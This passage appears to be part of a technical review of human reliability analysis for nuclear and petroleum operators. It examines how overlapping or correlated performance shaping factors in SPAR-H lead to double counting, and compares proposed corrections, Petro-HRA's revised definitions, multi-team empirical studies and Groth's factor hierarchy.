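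### Mediation in air accidents

A correlation between two factors doesn't show whether one works through the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Shaping Factor Dependency Assessment*, looked for such mediation in 872 air accident reports, using a list of 14 factors. They first used stepwise logistic regression, which adds or removes factors one at a time, and found that five significantly influenced crew error. They then split the factors' effects into a direct part and a part that passes through another factor.

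The indirect part was statistically significant in 16 of the 91 possible pairs of factors. It exceeded 20% in eight of those 16, and Wang and colleagues recommend that analysts take only those eight into account.

A 20% indirect effect can still cause considerable double counting. In the earlier invented example in which short time caused stress, short time multiplied errors by 7.5 in total and by 5 with stress held fixed. On the logarithmic scale, the indirect part was log(7.5 / 5) / log(7.5), or 20% of the total effect. Multiplying the total effect of time by the effect of stress gave an HEP that was 50% too high. If the threshold refers to this kind of share, it could exclude such pairs.

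The results also depend on assumptions about which factor comes first and whether something else causes both. Because all 872 events were accidents, the regression can only compare accidents that involved crew error with those that did not, and neither group represents ordinary flights.

### Discounting factors by their correlations

Su and colleagues use the Chinese correlations to reduce the SPAR-H multipliers. They reason that a factor closely correlated with the others carries less information of its own, so its multiplier should be nearer to 1.

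The calculation has three steps. The first is to take the size of each correlation, ignoring its sign, and subtract it from 1. For stress, the correlations with the other seven factors are .374, .681, −.159, −.091, −.168, .564 and −.130, so the results add up to 4.833. The second step is to divide each factor's total by the largest total, which is 5.773, for procedures. This gives stress a weight of 4.833 / 5.773 = 0.837 and procedures a weight of 1. In the last step, the weight *w* reduces the multiplier:

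modified multiplier = *w* × original multiplier + (1 − *w*).

High stress then has a multiplier of 0.837 × 2 + 0.163 = 1.84 instead of 2. The analyst puts the modified multipliers into the usual SPAR-H formulas.

### Discounting factors by expert-rated influence

A correlation between two factors doesn't show whether one influences the other more than the reverse. *Handling dependencies among performance shaping factors in SPAR-H through DEMATEL method* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts from judgements of how strongly each factor affects each of the others. DEMATEL, short for Decision-Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory, is a technique from the 1970s. Xu and colleagues used the influence ratings in the SPAR-H manual instead of recruiting experts, and scored low influence as 1, medium as 5 and high as 9.

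They divide every number by the largest total influence of any factor, which is 35, for stress. The direct influence of time on stress becomes 9 / 35 = 0.257, and so does that of stress on complexity. Time also influences complexity indirectly through stress, by 0.257 × 0.257 = 0.066. If *N* is the table of direct influences, adding up chains of every length gives the total influences:

*T* = *N* + *N*² + *N*³ + … = *N*(*I* − *N*)⁻¹,

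where *I* is the identity matrix.

For each factor, Xu and colleagues subtract the total influence it receives from the total it exerts. Training exerts 2.75 and receives 1.23, a net influence of 1.52. Time exerts 2.83 and receives 3.67, a net influence of −0.85. Because some results are negative, they add 6.85, the sum of the results' absolute values, to each one. They then divide each new value by the largest, which gives training a weight of 1 and time a weight of 0.72. The last step is the same as in the other method.

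Both papers apply their corrections to an example from the SPAR-H manual, in which operators must restore the system that removes leftover heat from a reactor after shutdown. Four factors affect the diagnosis:

| | SPAR-H | Su and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High stress | 2 | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| High training | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Symptom-oriented procedures | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
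| Poor interface | 10 | 9.65 | 9.30 |
| HEP for diagnosis | 0.0500 | 0.0459 | 0.0477 |
| HEP for action | 0.00125 | 0.00135 | 0.00124 |
| Total HEP | 0.05125 | 0.04726 | 0.04891 |

(The modified multipliers that Su and colleagues print are actually those of the DEMATEL method. The table uses the ones that follow from their own weights, which reproduce their HEPs.)

The corrections lower the total by 8% and 5%. Su and colleagues take the general agreement between the two methods as a sign that theirs is effective. But both methods use the same formula to shrink multipliers towards 1, so similar weights will give similar results whether or not the formula is right.

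### Why the discounts can miss the double counting

In this example, both methods discount stress even though time and complexity are at their nominal levels. Stress generally occurs alongside haste and complexity, but neither contributes to this estimate, so the analyst cannot have counted them twice.

The opposite problem appears in the previous section's case of barely adequate time, high stress and moderate complexity. The product is 40, but it should be 20 if the stress comes only from the shortage of time. The weights from correlations reduce it to 31.9 and the DEMATEL weights to 23.8, whatever the cause of the stress. SPAR-H's own adjustment formula has the same defect.

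Dividing by the largest total causes another problem in Su and colleagues' method. If every pair of factors had a correlation of .9, all eight totals would be equal and every weight would be 1, so the method would make no correction for eight factors that were almost interchangeable. It also discounts negative correlations as heavily as positive ones, although a negative correlation means that two harmful ratings rarely occur together.

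In the DEMATEL method, the size of the discount depends largely on the number that Xu and colleagues add to avoid negative weights. Doubling that number would raise the weight for time from 0.72 to 0.84. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas are possible. The influence ratings can also depend on the judgement of very few people. *Human error contribution to accidents in the manufacturing sector* (La Fata, Adelfio and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of DEMATEL to weaving, with ratings from three respondents at three textile companies.

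Both corrections affect favourable factors more than harmful ones. With a weight of 0.72, a multiplier of 10 falls by a quarter to 7.5, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises three and a half times to 0.35. When Xu and colleagues set six factors in a diagnosis to favourable levels, their method raised the HEP from 0.000010 to 0.000161. The difference comes from weighting the multipliers rather than their logarithms, not from evidence that favourable factors overlap more, though caution about favourable factors is reasonable.

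The choice of formula also has a large effect. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, assume that if high complexity multiplies errors by 5, part of the increase comes from the stress that usually accompanies it. They use the Korean correlation of .588 between the two and assume that the multipliers follow a normal distribution with equal spread. The multiplier *x* for complexity alone then satisfies

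*x* × (1 + 0.588 × (*x* − 1)) = 5,

which gives 2.59. The same multiplier of 5 becomes 4.39 with the weights of Su and colleagues and 3.86 with those of Xu and colleagues. The argument of Takao and colleagues is the most convincing of the three, because multipliers from crude comparisons do include the effects of accompanying conditions. But it requires that the SPAR-H multipliers came from such comparisons. Most of them come from the THERP handbook, and Takao and colleagues themselves note that the origin of its data is unclear.

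### What would validate a correction

Su et al. and Xu et al. call their results more reasonable than those of ordinary SPAR-H, but they compare them only with other calculations, not with observed errors. A lower estimate is not necessarily better, because any discount will appear to help if SPAR-H overestimates errors for a reason other than double counting.

A proper test would vary time pressure and other sources of stress separately, so that some crews were hurried but calm and others were stressed with ample time. Researchers could then check which method best predicted the error rates of crews whose data they had not used to set the weights. The comparison should include a uniform reduction of all multipliers. If that predicted errors equally well, using the correlations or influence ratings would not have improved the predictions.

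Such a test would need many attempts. For an action with barely adequate time, high stress and moderate complexity, ordinary SPAR-H predicts about 38 errors in a thousand attempts after its adjustment. The correlation method predicts 31 and DEMATEL predicts 23. The number of errors would typically vary by five or six by chance, so even a thousand attempts under these conditions would not reliably distinguish 38 from 31, or 31 from 23. The experiment by Park and colleagues had 36 runs, although each run included many instructions.

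*Rancor-HUNTER* describes a simplified plant simulator that classifies operators' behaviour automatically and makes large samples feasible. To update one of its methods, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to revisit two existing datasets: HuREX, from licensed operators in full-scope simulators, and SHEEP, which complements such studies. That work examined the effects of self-checking, checking by colleagues and automation, not the combined effects of time, stress and complexity.

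Several studies from 2026 use ratings or address a different kind of dependence. *Analysis of Causal Relationships in Performance Shaping Factors* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies DEMATEL and Pearson correlations to ten factors in digital control rooms and builds a causal model from the results. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) draws causal links among factors that affect operators' awareness of the situation, based on expert consensus and correlations between 11 factors. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) uses experiments to estimate how failure at one action affects the next. Estimating how factors combine within a single action would require error rates for each combination of conditions.

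## Analysts who rate the same circumstance under different factors

The corrections for correlated factors discount the multipliers but leave the analysts' ratings unchanged. If two factors overlap because of their definitions, rewriting the definitions is a more direct remedy. A Norwegian project in the 2010s did this when adapting SPAR-H to the petroleum industry. The new method, Petro-HRA, covers operators' responses once an accident has begun. The Research Council of Norway and the oil company Statoil (now Equinor) sponsored it.

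Karin Laumann and Martin Rasmussen, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, examined the SPAR-H factors for the project in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors* (2014). They drew on research into how each condition affects performance, interviews with consultants who had used SPAR-H in the industry, and some completed analyses. A companion paper, *The Suitability of the SPAR-H "Ergonomics/HMI" PSF in a Computerized Control Room* (Rasmussen and Laumann, 2014), describes the first five interviews. Several of the analysts said they often disagreed with colleagues about which factors applied to a situation. One had judged an interface good in general but unclear in a respect that mattered to the scenario, and found it hard to choose between "good" and "poor". The multipliers for those levels are 0.5 and 10, so the choice changes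 the HEP by a factor of 20.

Five interviews can show that such disagreements happen, but not how often. Neither paper gave several analysts the same case and measured their agreement. The evidence for overlap comes mostly from the wording of the SPAR-H documents.

### Time pressure under two factors

Time pressure is the clearest overlap. Whaley and colleagues place it under stress and exclude it from available time. But in 2006, Boring and five co-authors, including Whaley, had written that available time could also refer to perceived time pressure, the feeling of having to hurry no matter how much time there is. Whaley and colleagues took most of their advice on the factors from that document but reversed it on this point. Two analysts could therefore both follow official guidance and rate the same hurried crew under different factors.

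Laumann and Rasmussen regard time pressure as the key element of available time and would move it to that factor. They also suggest that the overlap may explain why ratings of time and stress were highly correlated in US incident reports.

Suppose a crew has barely adequate time for a diagnosis, with a nominal error rate of 0.01, and the situation is otherwise ordinary. The HEP depends on where the analyst records the shortage of time:

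| Shortage rated under | HEP if the analyst calls the stress high | HEP if the analyst calls the stress extreme |
|---|---:|---:|
| Available time only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Stress only | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The table shows two faults. An analyst who rates a shortage of time under both available time and stress counts it twice, and gets an HEP two or five times as high as from available time alone. If one analyst rates it only under available time and another only under stress, neither double-counts, but their estimates still differ by a factor of two or five.

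A rule that reduces disagreement among analysts can leave double counting in place, and vice versa. If every analyst had to rate a shortage of time under both factors, they would agree more closely, but all of them would double count. If analysts only had to avoid rating anything twice, double counting would stop, but some would still report 0.10 and others 0.02. A definition that assigns time pressure to one factor addresses both problems, provided that analysts interpret it in the same way.

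### Other overlaps in SPAR-H

Laumann and Rasmussen argue that any of the other seven factors could count as a stressor. Noise and heat, for example, seem to belong with ergonomics. They found that the other factors covered every part of the stress factor except "threat stress", the fear of physical or psychological harm.

Procedures overlap with work processes. Analysts rate the availability and quality of a procedure under procedures, but whether the crew uses it under work processes. If no procedure exists, the multiplier is 50. If the crew has a procedure and ignores it, the multiplier for poor work processes is 5 for an action and 2 for a diagnosis. Laumann and Rasmussen consider this illogical, since the operators are working without instructions in both cases. A crew also cannot use a procedure that doesn't exist, so an analyst might rate a missing procedure under either factor or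 both. For an action with a nominal rate of 0.001, the HEP could be 0.05 with the procedures multiplier, 0.005 with the work processes multiplier, or 0.25 with both.

Procedures also overlap with complexity. If a task requires operators to switch repeatedly between procedures, the SPAR-H manual places the difficulty under complexity, but Laumann and Rasmussen see it as a problem with the procedures.

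The broadest factor is work processes, which includes safety culture, planning, communication, supervision, and a company's relations with its regulator. Laumann and Rasmussen found the definition so vague that they had trouble deciding which research to look for. They also point out that safety culture overlaps with procedures and training.

The multipliers for the interface factor are a less obvious source of overlap. According to Rasmussen and Laumann, they come mainly from the THERP handbook, in which the "man-machine interface" includes written instructions and communication between people. SPAR-H has other factors for these, so the interface multipliers could already include part of those factors' effect. The overlap may matter little in practice, because the THERP values behind the harmful multipliers concern labels and controls. SPAR-H's developers also left out a higher THERP value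 that assumed high stress, which SPAR-H treats separately.

### The revised factors

In 2014, Laumann and Rasmussen proposed narrowing the stress factor to threat stress, combining the availability, quality and use of procedures, and splitting work processes into teamwork and attitudes to safety. They also wanted analysts to rate training by how often operators had practised the task or scenario rather than by months in the job. They cited a meta-analysis which found that amount of experience and experience with the specific task were more closely related to performance than length of service.

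Laumann and Rasmussen (2016), in *Suggested improvements to the definitions of Standardized Plant Analysis of Risk-Human Reliability*, extended the revision to all eight factors. They also recommended keeping only one of SPAR-H's two nominal tasks, because analysts have difficulty telling diagnosis from action. Bye, Laumann and colleagues (2016), in *Petro-HRA, a New Method for Human Reliability Analysis in the Petroleum Industry*, describe the resulting method, which has a nominal rate of 0.01 for every task and nine factors:

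| Closest SPAR-H factor | Petro-HRA factor | Harmful multipliers | Helpful multiplier |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Available time | Available time | 10, 50, failure certain | 0.1 |
| Stress | Threat stress | 2, 5, 25 | None |
| Complexity | Task complexity | 2, 10, 50 | 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Experience and training | 5, 15, 50, failure certain | 0.1 |
| Procedures | Procedures | 5, 20, 50 | 0.5 |
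| Ergonomics and interface | Human-machine interface | 10, 50, failure certain | 0.5 |
| Ergonomics and interface | Physical working environment | 10, failure certain | None |
| Work processes | Adequacy of organization | 10, 50 | 0.5 |
| Work processes | Teamwork | 2, 10, 50 | 0.5 |

The final method, Petro-HRA, departs from some of the 2014 proposals. Laumann and Rasmussen had suggested replacing fitness for duty with fatigue, but Petro-HRA includes neither. They had also doubted that noise and temperature affect performance enough to include, but Petro-HRA has a factor for the physical working environment, and its mildest harmful multiplier is 10.

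Bye and colleagues instruct analysts to judge whether each factor affects the task. If it does, the analyst compares the most suitable level with those just above and below it, then records specific reasons for the choice. After calculating the human error probability, the analyst checks whether it is reasonable and sets any result above 1 to 1 instead of using SPAR-H's adjustment formula.

The new multipliers in Petro-HRA reduce the effect of rating a circumstance under different factors because they are more equal, but they increase the effect of counting it twice because they are larger. Suppose an unclear display makes a diagnosis harder, and one analyst rates it as moderate complexity while another rates it as a poor interface. In SPAR-H the multipliers are 2 and 10, which give HEPs of 0.02 and 0.10. In Petro-HRA the moderate level of each factor has a multiplier of 10, so both analysts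 get 0.10 and their disagreement does not affect the result. But an analyst who rates the display under both factors gets 0.20 in SPAR-H and 1.0 in Petro-HRA.

With a single nominal rate of 0.01, analysts no longer choose between diagnosis and action, a choice that changed the starting value by a factor of ten. If an action has become automatic through practice, the analyst applies the training multiplier of 0.1 and gets 0.001, which is SPAR-H's nominal rate for actions. However, practice also makes a task seem simple. An analyst who also credits the same practice under complexity gets 0.0001, which makes the operator look ten times as reliable.

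### Thirteen teams analyse the same accidents

Two large studies tested how much estimates differ when several teams analyse the same events. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) reports on the first, in which thirteen teams used a variety of methods to predict crews' performance in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews faced two kinds of accident, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater to the steam generators, each in a basic and a complex version. The teams estimated HEPs for fifteen possible failures without knowing how the crews had performed.

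The estimates varied significantly from method to method, for both easy and difficult actions. No method was consistently more cautious than the others. All fourteen crews identified and isolated the ruptured steam generator in the basic version, and seven failed to do so in the complex one. Yet some teams' HEPs varied by less than a factor of ten across actions of very different difficulty.

One of the experimenters' decisions about which factors had affected the crews also suggests a way to separate time from other problems. In the complex loss of feedwater, two of the three steam-generator level readings had failed, which hid the signal to start emergency cooling. The experimenters rated the indications as a main cause of difficulty and time as adequate, because a crew that noticed the signal would have had enough time to act. An analyst might instead have rated time as harmful, because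 crews that missed the signal ran out of time.

Two teams used the same method in only one case, so the study could not reliably separate differences between methods from differences between analysts. A second study addressed this limitation.

### Nine teams, four methods

In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), nine teams applied four methods. At least two teams used each method, and two used SPAR-H. The teams visited a US nuclear plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed trainers, then estimated HEPs for five possible failures in three scenarios. Four of the plant's crews ran the scenarios in its simulator, although a fault kept one crew from finishing one of them.

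Teams using the same method usually produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other. SPAR-H appeared somewhat less consistent than the other methods, but Forester and colleagues caution that two or three teams per method are too few to be sure. They also found that teams with similar HEPs sometimes had quite different reasons for them, so the agreement may have been partly luck.

The two SPAR-H teams rated the same misleading reading under different factors. After a loss of feedwater, crews had to start emergency cooling despite a misleading reading of the flow from the backup supply. Team 1 rated the reading under complexity, which has a maximum multiplier of 5. Team 2 rated it under interface as a misleading indicator, with a multiplier of 50. Forester and colleagues consider both choices reasonable. Team 1 also rated the control room's lack of an indication for a valve under interface,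 but used a multiplier of only 10 to avoid counting the misleading reading again.

A much larger disagreement, between two SPAR-H teams, was about the levels of the same factors and had little to do with overlapping definitions. It concerned the easiest action, isolating a steam generator after a standard tube rupture, which crews practise often. The nine teams' estimates for this action ranged over about three orders of magnitude. For the diagnosis, SPAR-H Team 1 gave complexity a multiplier of 0.1 and available time 0.1, while Team 2 gave complexity 5 and available time 1. Those two ratings alone would make the HEPs differ by a factor of 500. Forester and colleagues find Team 2's complexity rating poorly justified for such a well-practised task, and note that the team had recognised that there was enough time.

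Analysts can also have trouble placing a circumstance when a method has no specific factor for it. Team 2 noted that two people with different backgrounds would look at the flow reading, so one of them might question it, but found no SPAR-H factor that specifically covered this. Forester and colleagues suggest it could go under work processes, which they call a "catch-all". Petro-HRA's separate teamwork factor seems a better fit.

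Some of the differences arose before any team chose a multiplier. SPAR-H Team 1 rated each action as a whole, while Team 2 divided it into subtasks and added the results. With another method, assuming that a response would take nine minutes instead of seven raised the HEP for the hardest action from 0.01 to 1.0. Forester and colleagues list the choice and rating of factors as one of thirteen contributors to the differences between teams. The list does not include how much each contributed, so it cannot be used to calculate the share due to overlapping definitions.

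The teams' estimates were sometimes too low. The hardest action required crews to stop the reactor coolant pumps and start another pump within about eight minutes, and no crew started that pump in time. SPAR-H Team 1 nevertheless rated the available time as nominal, and most of the other teams also appear to have underestimated the difficulty. Stricter rules against double counting would not correct an estimate that is too low because it leaves out the main problem.

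### Whether tighter definitions reduce the spread

Bye and colleagues wrote Petro-HRA's definitions partly to reduce variability between analysts, but they do not report testing whether the definitions do so. The method, published in 2017, has been revised once. The Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), which led the original project, describes the revision on its page *The Petro-HRA Project*. In 2020, Equinor funded IFE and the consultancy DNV to review ten completed analyses and interview users. IFE and DNV then clarified parts of the text and added examples. Such a review can find instructions that users struggle with, but measuring consistency requires several analysts to rate the same task, and IFE does not mention such a comparison.

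Petro-HRA's additional levels may also make analysts less likely to agree. Rasmussen and Laumann had warned that analysts are unlikely to agree if they must choose between subtly different levels. In 2016, Laumann and Rasmussen wanted both to increase agreement between analysts and to offer more finely graded levels. Training has three levels in SPAR-H and six in Petro-HRA, so analysts have more chances to disagree, but each disagreement may change the HEP less. Moving from nominal to low training multiplies a diagnosis HEP by 10 in SPAR-H. In Petro-HRA, moving from nominal to the first harmful level multiplies the HEP by 5, and the next step multiplies it by a further 3.

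A direct test could repeat the US design, with several teams using SPAR-H and several using Petro-HRA on the same events. It would need to compare the ratings as well as the HEPs. If SPAR-H Team 1 had given complexity its maximum multiplier of 5, multiplying that by its interface rating of 10 would have given 50, the same as Team 2's rating for interface alone. The two teams' HEPs could then have matched even though they had placed the misleading reading under different factors.

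## Replacing overlapping lists with three factors or a hierarchy

Petro-HRA kept a list about as long as SPAR-H's and rewrote the definitions. A more drastic remedy for overlap is to design a new list in which each factor covers something different. Researchers have tried both cutting the list to three factors and expanding it to about 60 factors arranged in levels.

### Three factors

In 2006 William Galyean, of Idaho National Laboratory, proposed that three factors could account for all of human performance: the individual, the organization and the environment. Lists of factors had been growing until then. SPAR-H went from six factors to eight during its development, some people wanted a ninth, and a few newer methods had 50 or more. Boring, who reports the proposal, says it would give analysts less work, and that three factors might be few enough to be truly separate, which would rule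 out double counting. He adds that many of the factors on the NRC's 2005 list of good practices can be measured only in relation to one another.

The short list prevents some double counting. Shortage of time and complexity both belong to the environment, so an analyst cannot rate a slow, difficult task separately for each. But the boundary between individual and environment is no clearer than before, so an analyst could still rate a shortage of time under environment and the alarm it causes under individual.

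A short list also leaves open how conditions combine. If time is barely adequate and the interface is poor, SPAR-H multiplies the error rate by 10 for each problem, which is meant to account for their combined effect. With Galyean's list, the analyst gives the environment a single rating, so somebody must still decide how much worse an environment with both problems is than one with only one of them.

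Boring replied to Galyean that the right number of factors depends on their purpose. A few are usually enough for a rough first estimate of an HEP. A longer list can make the estimate finer, but not more accurate unless its multipliers are based on good data. Three factors are too few for finding possible errors and fixing their causes. A designer who is told that a control room may worsen the operators' "environment" learns little about what to change.

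To show what more detail could offer, Boring splits the interface factor into nine rules of good software design, such as giving good error messages and using the users' own language. Each rule has a multiplier between 0.1 and 10, which is borrowed from SPAR-H's interface factor and has not been validated. A designer could learn much more from nine ratings than from one, but the rules overlap. An error message full of jargon breaks both of the rules above. If both get the worst rating, their multipliers combine to 100, while the single interface factor would give 10.

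The obvious compromise is to use a long list of factors for diagnosis and a short one for calculation, with a fixed mapping between them.

### About 60 factors in six groups

Groth built such a list in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* (2009), a University of Maryland dissertation supervised by Ali Mosleh. Groth and Mosleh later published the hierarchy in a journal article, *A data-informed PIF hierarchy for model-based Human Reliability Analysis* (2012). They point out that more than a dozen methods use such factors but share no standard set, and that existing definitions are too loose for analysts to interpret consistently.

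Groth's main source was the Human Event Repository and Analysis (HERA), an NRC database of incidents at nuclear plants. HERA had 11 factors and more than 250 detailed entries under them, taken from several methods. Some entries were near duplicates. Inadequate supervision, for example, appeared under both work processes and team dynamics, so the two factors would be perfectly correlated in any set of errors that involved poor supervision. Groth sorted the entries into a structure based on IDAC, a model of how crew members take in information, decide and act, and revised the result after workshops with international experts. About 40% of HERA's entries could have gone under more than one of the new factors, so for those Groth placed each error after reading the analysts' comments on it.

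The top level has six groups:

| Group | Factors at the second level |
|---|---|
| Organization | Training program; corrective action program; other programs; safety culture; management activities; workplace adequacy; resources |
| Team | Communication; direct supervision; coordination; cohesion; role awareness |
| Person | Attention; physical and psychological abilities; morale, motivation and attitude; knowledge and experience; skills; familiarity with the situation; bias |
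| Machine | Human-system interface; system responses |
| Situation | External environment; hardware and software conditions; task load; time load; other loads; task complexity |
| Stressors | Perceived severity and urgency of the situation; perceived responsibility for and impact of decisions |

Many of these divide further. Resources, for example, consists of procedures, tools and necessary information, each divided into availability and quality. A missing procedure is an availability problem, and a procedure with a wrong step is a quality problem. If the right tool is on the bench and the worker picks up another, the problem is the worker's knowledge or habits, which belong to the person group. This division gives the lack of a procedure a single place, whereas SPAR-H let an analyst rate it under either of two factors, which Laumann and Rasmussen found illogical.

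Groth also sets out six rules for any list of factors:

- The analysis concerns one person's error. When a mechanic reassembled a valve wrongly and a more experienced colleague failed to notice, HERA's analysts recorded two errors.
- Only conditions that act directly on that person count. If a procedure contains a wrong step, the analyst rates the procedure as poor and ignores whatever distracted its writer.
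- Analysts divide every incident in the same way, and start a new entry when the actor, goal, means or outcome changes.
- Definitions do not overlap, so each observation has one place.
- Each factor can be good or bad, as with "adequacy of procedures" instead of "poor procedures".
- Visible behaviour can indicate a hidden factor but is not itself a factor. Skipping a step in a procedure, for instance, is a sign of the worker's attitude.

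Only the rule against overlap addresses definitions, but two of the others also prevent double counting. The rule about direct influences keeps an analyst from counting both a bad procedure and its causes, and the rule about behaviour prevents counting both a careless attitude and the careless behaviour that revealed it.

The levels of the hierarchy let an analyst keep the detail for diagnosis and merge factors for calculation. Groth suggests merging a factor with its neighbours if it was inadequate in fewer than 10% of the errors, and splitting it if it was inadequate in more than 90%. For example, the available data could not separate the quality of procedures from their availability, so Groth merged the two. Groth then merged procedures, tools and information into a single factor, resources.

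### A hurried crew and an unfamiliar fault

Suppose a crew is short of time and faces a fault it has never seen. The table compares where an analyst could record these conditions on the NRC's list of good practices and in the hierarchy.

| Fact about the situation | NRC list | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs more time than there is | Time available; workload, time pressure and stress | Task load |
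| The operators feel that they have too little time | Workload, time pressure and stress | Time load |
| They sense that serious harm is close | Workload, time pressure and stress | Perceived urgency |
| They have not met this fault before | Complexity; training and experience | Familiarity with the situation |
| The readings are ambiguous | Complexity | Task complexity |

On the NRC's list, the shortage of time could go in two places. So could the unfamiliarity, because the list's definition of complexity includes how familiar the situation is. In the hierarchy, each fact has one place, and a designer or trainer can see which of the five needs attention.

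The boundaries between the first three rows are still hard to apply. Groth assigned most of HERA's entries about limited time to task load because they describe the task and not the operator's feelings, but listed the workshop experts' term "time availability" beside time load. Groth's example of time load is an operator who conveyed a sense of urgency and made a colleague feel pressured. The example of perceived urgency, from another error in the same incident, is almost identical. Groth acknowledges that the stressor group cannot be fully separate from the others because it concerns how people perceive the situation. Groth also acknowledges that familiarity overlaps with knowledge and bias.

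Merging factors removes some of this remaining overlap, depending on which ones are merged. Groth made one version with the six top-level groups and another with nine factors. In the nine-factor version, task load, time load and perceived urgency all belong to "loads and perceptions", so the analyst rates the shortage of time once. In the six-factor version, the two loads belong to the situation group and perceived urgency belongs to the stressors group, so the analyst could count the shortage twice.

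### Distinct factors that still vary together

Groth distinguishes separate definitions from statistical independence. Definitions are separate if an analyst can place every observation under exactly one factor, and analysts can judge this by reading the definitions. They need data to tell whether two factors are independent, meaning that knowing the state of one gives no information about the state of the other. For example, haste and complexity can have separate definitions and still occur together.

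To study how the factors vary, Groth used 158 human errors from 29 incidents, 25 from HERA and four from an earlier study. Each factor scored 1 if it was inadequate and 0 if it was adequate, normal or unknown. Only one of the 158 errors had any favourable rating, so the data contain almost no information about helpful conditions. Groth also notes that errors from the same incident are related, so strictly speaking there are 29 independent cases.

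The correlations are tetrachoric, meaning they treat each yes-or-no rating as a cut-off on an underlying continuous scale and estimate the correlation on that scale. They are usually larger than ordinary correlations between the same ratings. Even with the new definitions, time load had a correlation of .55 with the operators' perceptions of the situation, .53 with task load and .50 with complexity. Some leftover overlap may explain the correlation with perceptions, but is less likely to explain the one with complexity.

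Groth's published ratings for the nine-factor version show the same thing more directly. The "loads and perceptions" factor was inadequate in 65 errors and the "complexity" factor in 62. Both factors were inadequate in 37 errors, compared with about 25 or 26 expected if they were unrelated.

In the six-factor version, ten of the 15 correlations were below .30, which Groth takes as a sign that the groups are mostly separate and independent. The situation and stressor groups correlated at .19, but time load and perceptions, one factor from each group, correlated at .55. Merging a factor with others that behave differently can hide its relation to a factor in another group. A low correlation between broad groups is therefore weak evidence that their parts are unrelated, and this also applies to Galyean's three factors.

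Correlations among errors can also mislead in the other direction. Knowledge and attitude had a correlation of −.43. Attitude was inadequate in 45 of the 83 errors by people who lacked knowledge (54%), and in 60 of the other 75 (80%). Groth's explanation, that experienced staff take shortcuts while novices check the procedure, is plausible, but there is a simpler one. If poor knowledge and poor attitude each add to the probability of error, they will be negatively correlated among errors even if they are unrelated in ordinary work, as with time and stress in the earlier example of incident reports.

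Separate definitions also allow one factor to cause another, and Groth's definitions sometimes require the analyst to record both. If a broken display hides a reading the operator needs, both the interface and the availability of information are inadequate, and Groth treats the first as a cause of the second. Suppose, as an invented example, that each factor has a multiplier of 5 and the display affects the operator only by hiding the reading. The correct multiplier is then 5, but multiplying the two factors gives 25. The estimate is five times too high even though the analyst applied the definitions correctly.

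Groth wanted the factors in the hierarchy to have separate definitions so that any remaining correlation would reflect real relations between conditions, which a causal model could then represent. This is a sound reason for redefining the factors, but the hierarchy was not designed for multiplication, so an analyst who put the new list into the old formula would gain much less from it.

### Four error contexts

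Groth also looked for interaction, the remaining way distinct factors can make the product wrong. Groth applied factor analysis to the ratings of the 158 errors to identify "error contexts", which are combinations of factors that supposedly raise the probability of error by more than the factors would separately. The table gives the number of errors in which each of the nine factors was inadequate, and the factor's loading on each context, which measures how strongly the two are related. Groth counts a factor as part of a context if its loading is above .3 in absolute value.

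| Factor | Errors (of 158) | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 59 | .67 | | | |
| Organizational culture | 76 | | .75 | −.65 | |
| Resources | 63 | | | | .98 |
| Team | 72 | .54 | | | |
| Attitude | 105 | | .74 | .64 | |
| Knowledge | 83 | | −.37 | | |
| Machine | 21 | | | | |
| Loads and perceptions | 65 | .72 | | .45 | |
| Complexity | 62 | .41 | | .35 | .34 |

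The first context, which accounts for the most variation, combines poor training, poor teamwork, heavy loads and complexity. In the second, people with adequate knowledge have a poor attitude in an organization with a poor culture. The third combines poor attitude, heavy loads and complexity where the culture is adequate. The fourth combines poor resources with complexity.

Complexity belongs to three of the four contexts, and Groth concludes that it is an important contributor to error. But its loadings are modest, and it was inadequate less often than most of the other factors. The nine-factor version also counts hardware and software faults as complexity, and such faults are common in the incidents that plants have to report. An analyst who gave each context its own multiplier could count a complex situation three times in the estimate.

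Boring finds partial support for Galyean's three factors in these four contexts. He relates the first context mainly to the individual, the second and third to the individual and the organization together, and the fourth to the environment and the individual. The individual appears in all four, which suggests that the three factors would be hard to separate in practice.

More seriously, factor analysis of errors cannot show that a combination raises the probability of error. Groth uses eigenvalues, which measure how much variation a group accounts for, to justify that interpretation. An eigenvalue above 1 means the group accounts for more variation than a single factor would on average. (The fourth context's was 0.98, but Groth kept it on other grounds.) A high eigenvalue shows that the ratings vary together, which they would also do if the conditions tended to occur together without making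 error more likely.

In the first section's invented example, short time and stress usually occurred together, and their combined effect was exactly the product of their separate effects. Among the resulting errors, 78% would involve both conditions and 8% neither, and the correlation between the two would be .47. For two variables, the larger eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 plus the size of their correlation, or 1.47 here. Short time and stress would therefore pass the test for an error context, as would any other two factors with a nonzero correlation.

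In Groth's ratings, all four factors of the first context were inadequate in 14 of the 158 errors, or 8.9%. If the factors were unrelated, one would expect only about four such errors. To find out whether the combination makes errors more likely, one also needs to know how often it occurs when people succeed. Groth gives the formula, an application of Bayes' theorem:

P(error | context) = P(context | error) × P(error) / [P(context | error) × P(error) + P(context | success) × P(success)].

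Take an overall error rate of 0.01. If the combination is also present in 8.9% of successes, the error rate in that context is still 0.01, so the combination makes no difference. If it is present in only 0.5% of successes, the rate is

0.089 × 0.01 / (0.089 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99) = 0.15.

The 158 errors fit both answers equally well. Even the second answer would not establish an interaction, because four separate effects could also raise the rate from 0.01 to 0.15.

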